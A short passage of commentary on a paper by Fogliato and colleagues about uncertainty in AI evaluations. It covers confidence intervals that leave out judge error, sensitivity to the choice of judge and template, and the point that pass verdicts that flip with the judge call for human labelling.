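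The intervals in the paper cover only chance variation in the sample of conversations, and Fogliato and colleagues state that the intervals exclude judge error. They chose the judges, simulated users and standards of evidence deliberately rather than sampling them from a larger set, so they leave generalizability theory for cases where someone can define that set. They advise against treating a gap between systems as decisive if switching to another reasonable measurement choice shifts the results by more than that gap.

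That advice works for pass marks as well. If a model passes under every judge and template the evaluator considers acceptable, the verdict doesn't depend on a variance component that is hard to estimate from only three judges. If the verdict changes with the judge, as it does for all three systems here, a wider error bar would reflect the uncertainty but wouldn't show which judge to believe. People have to label some of the disputed answers to determine that.
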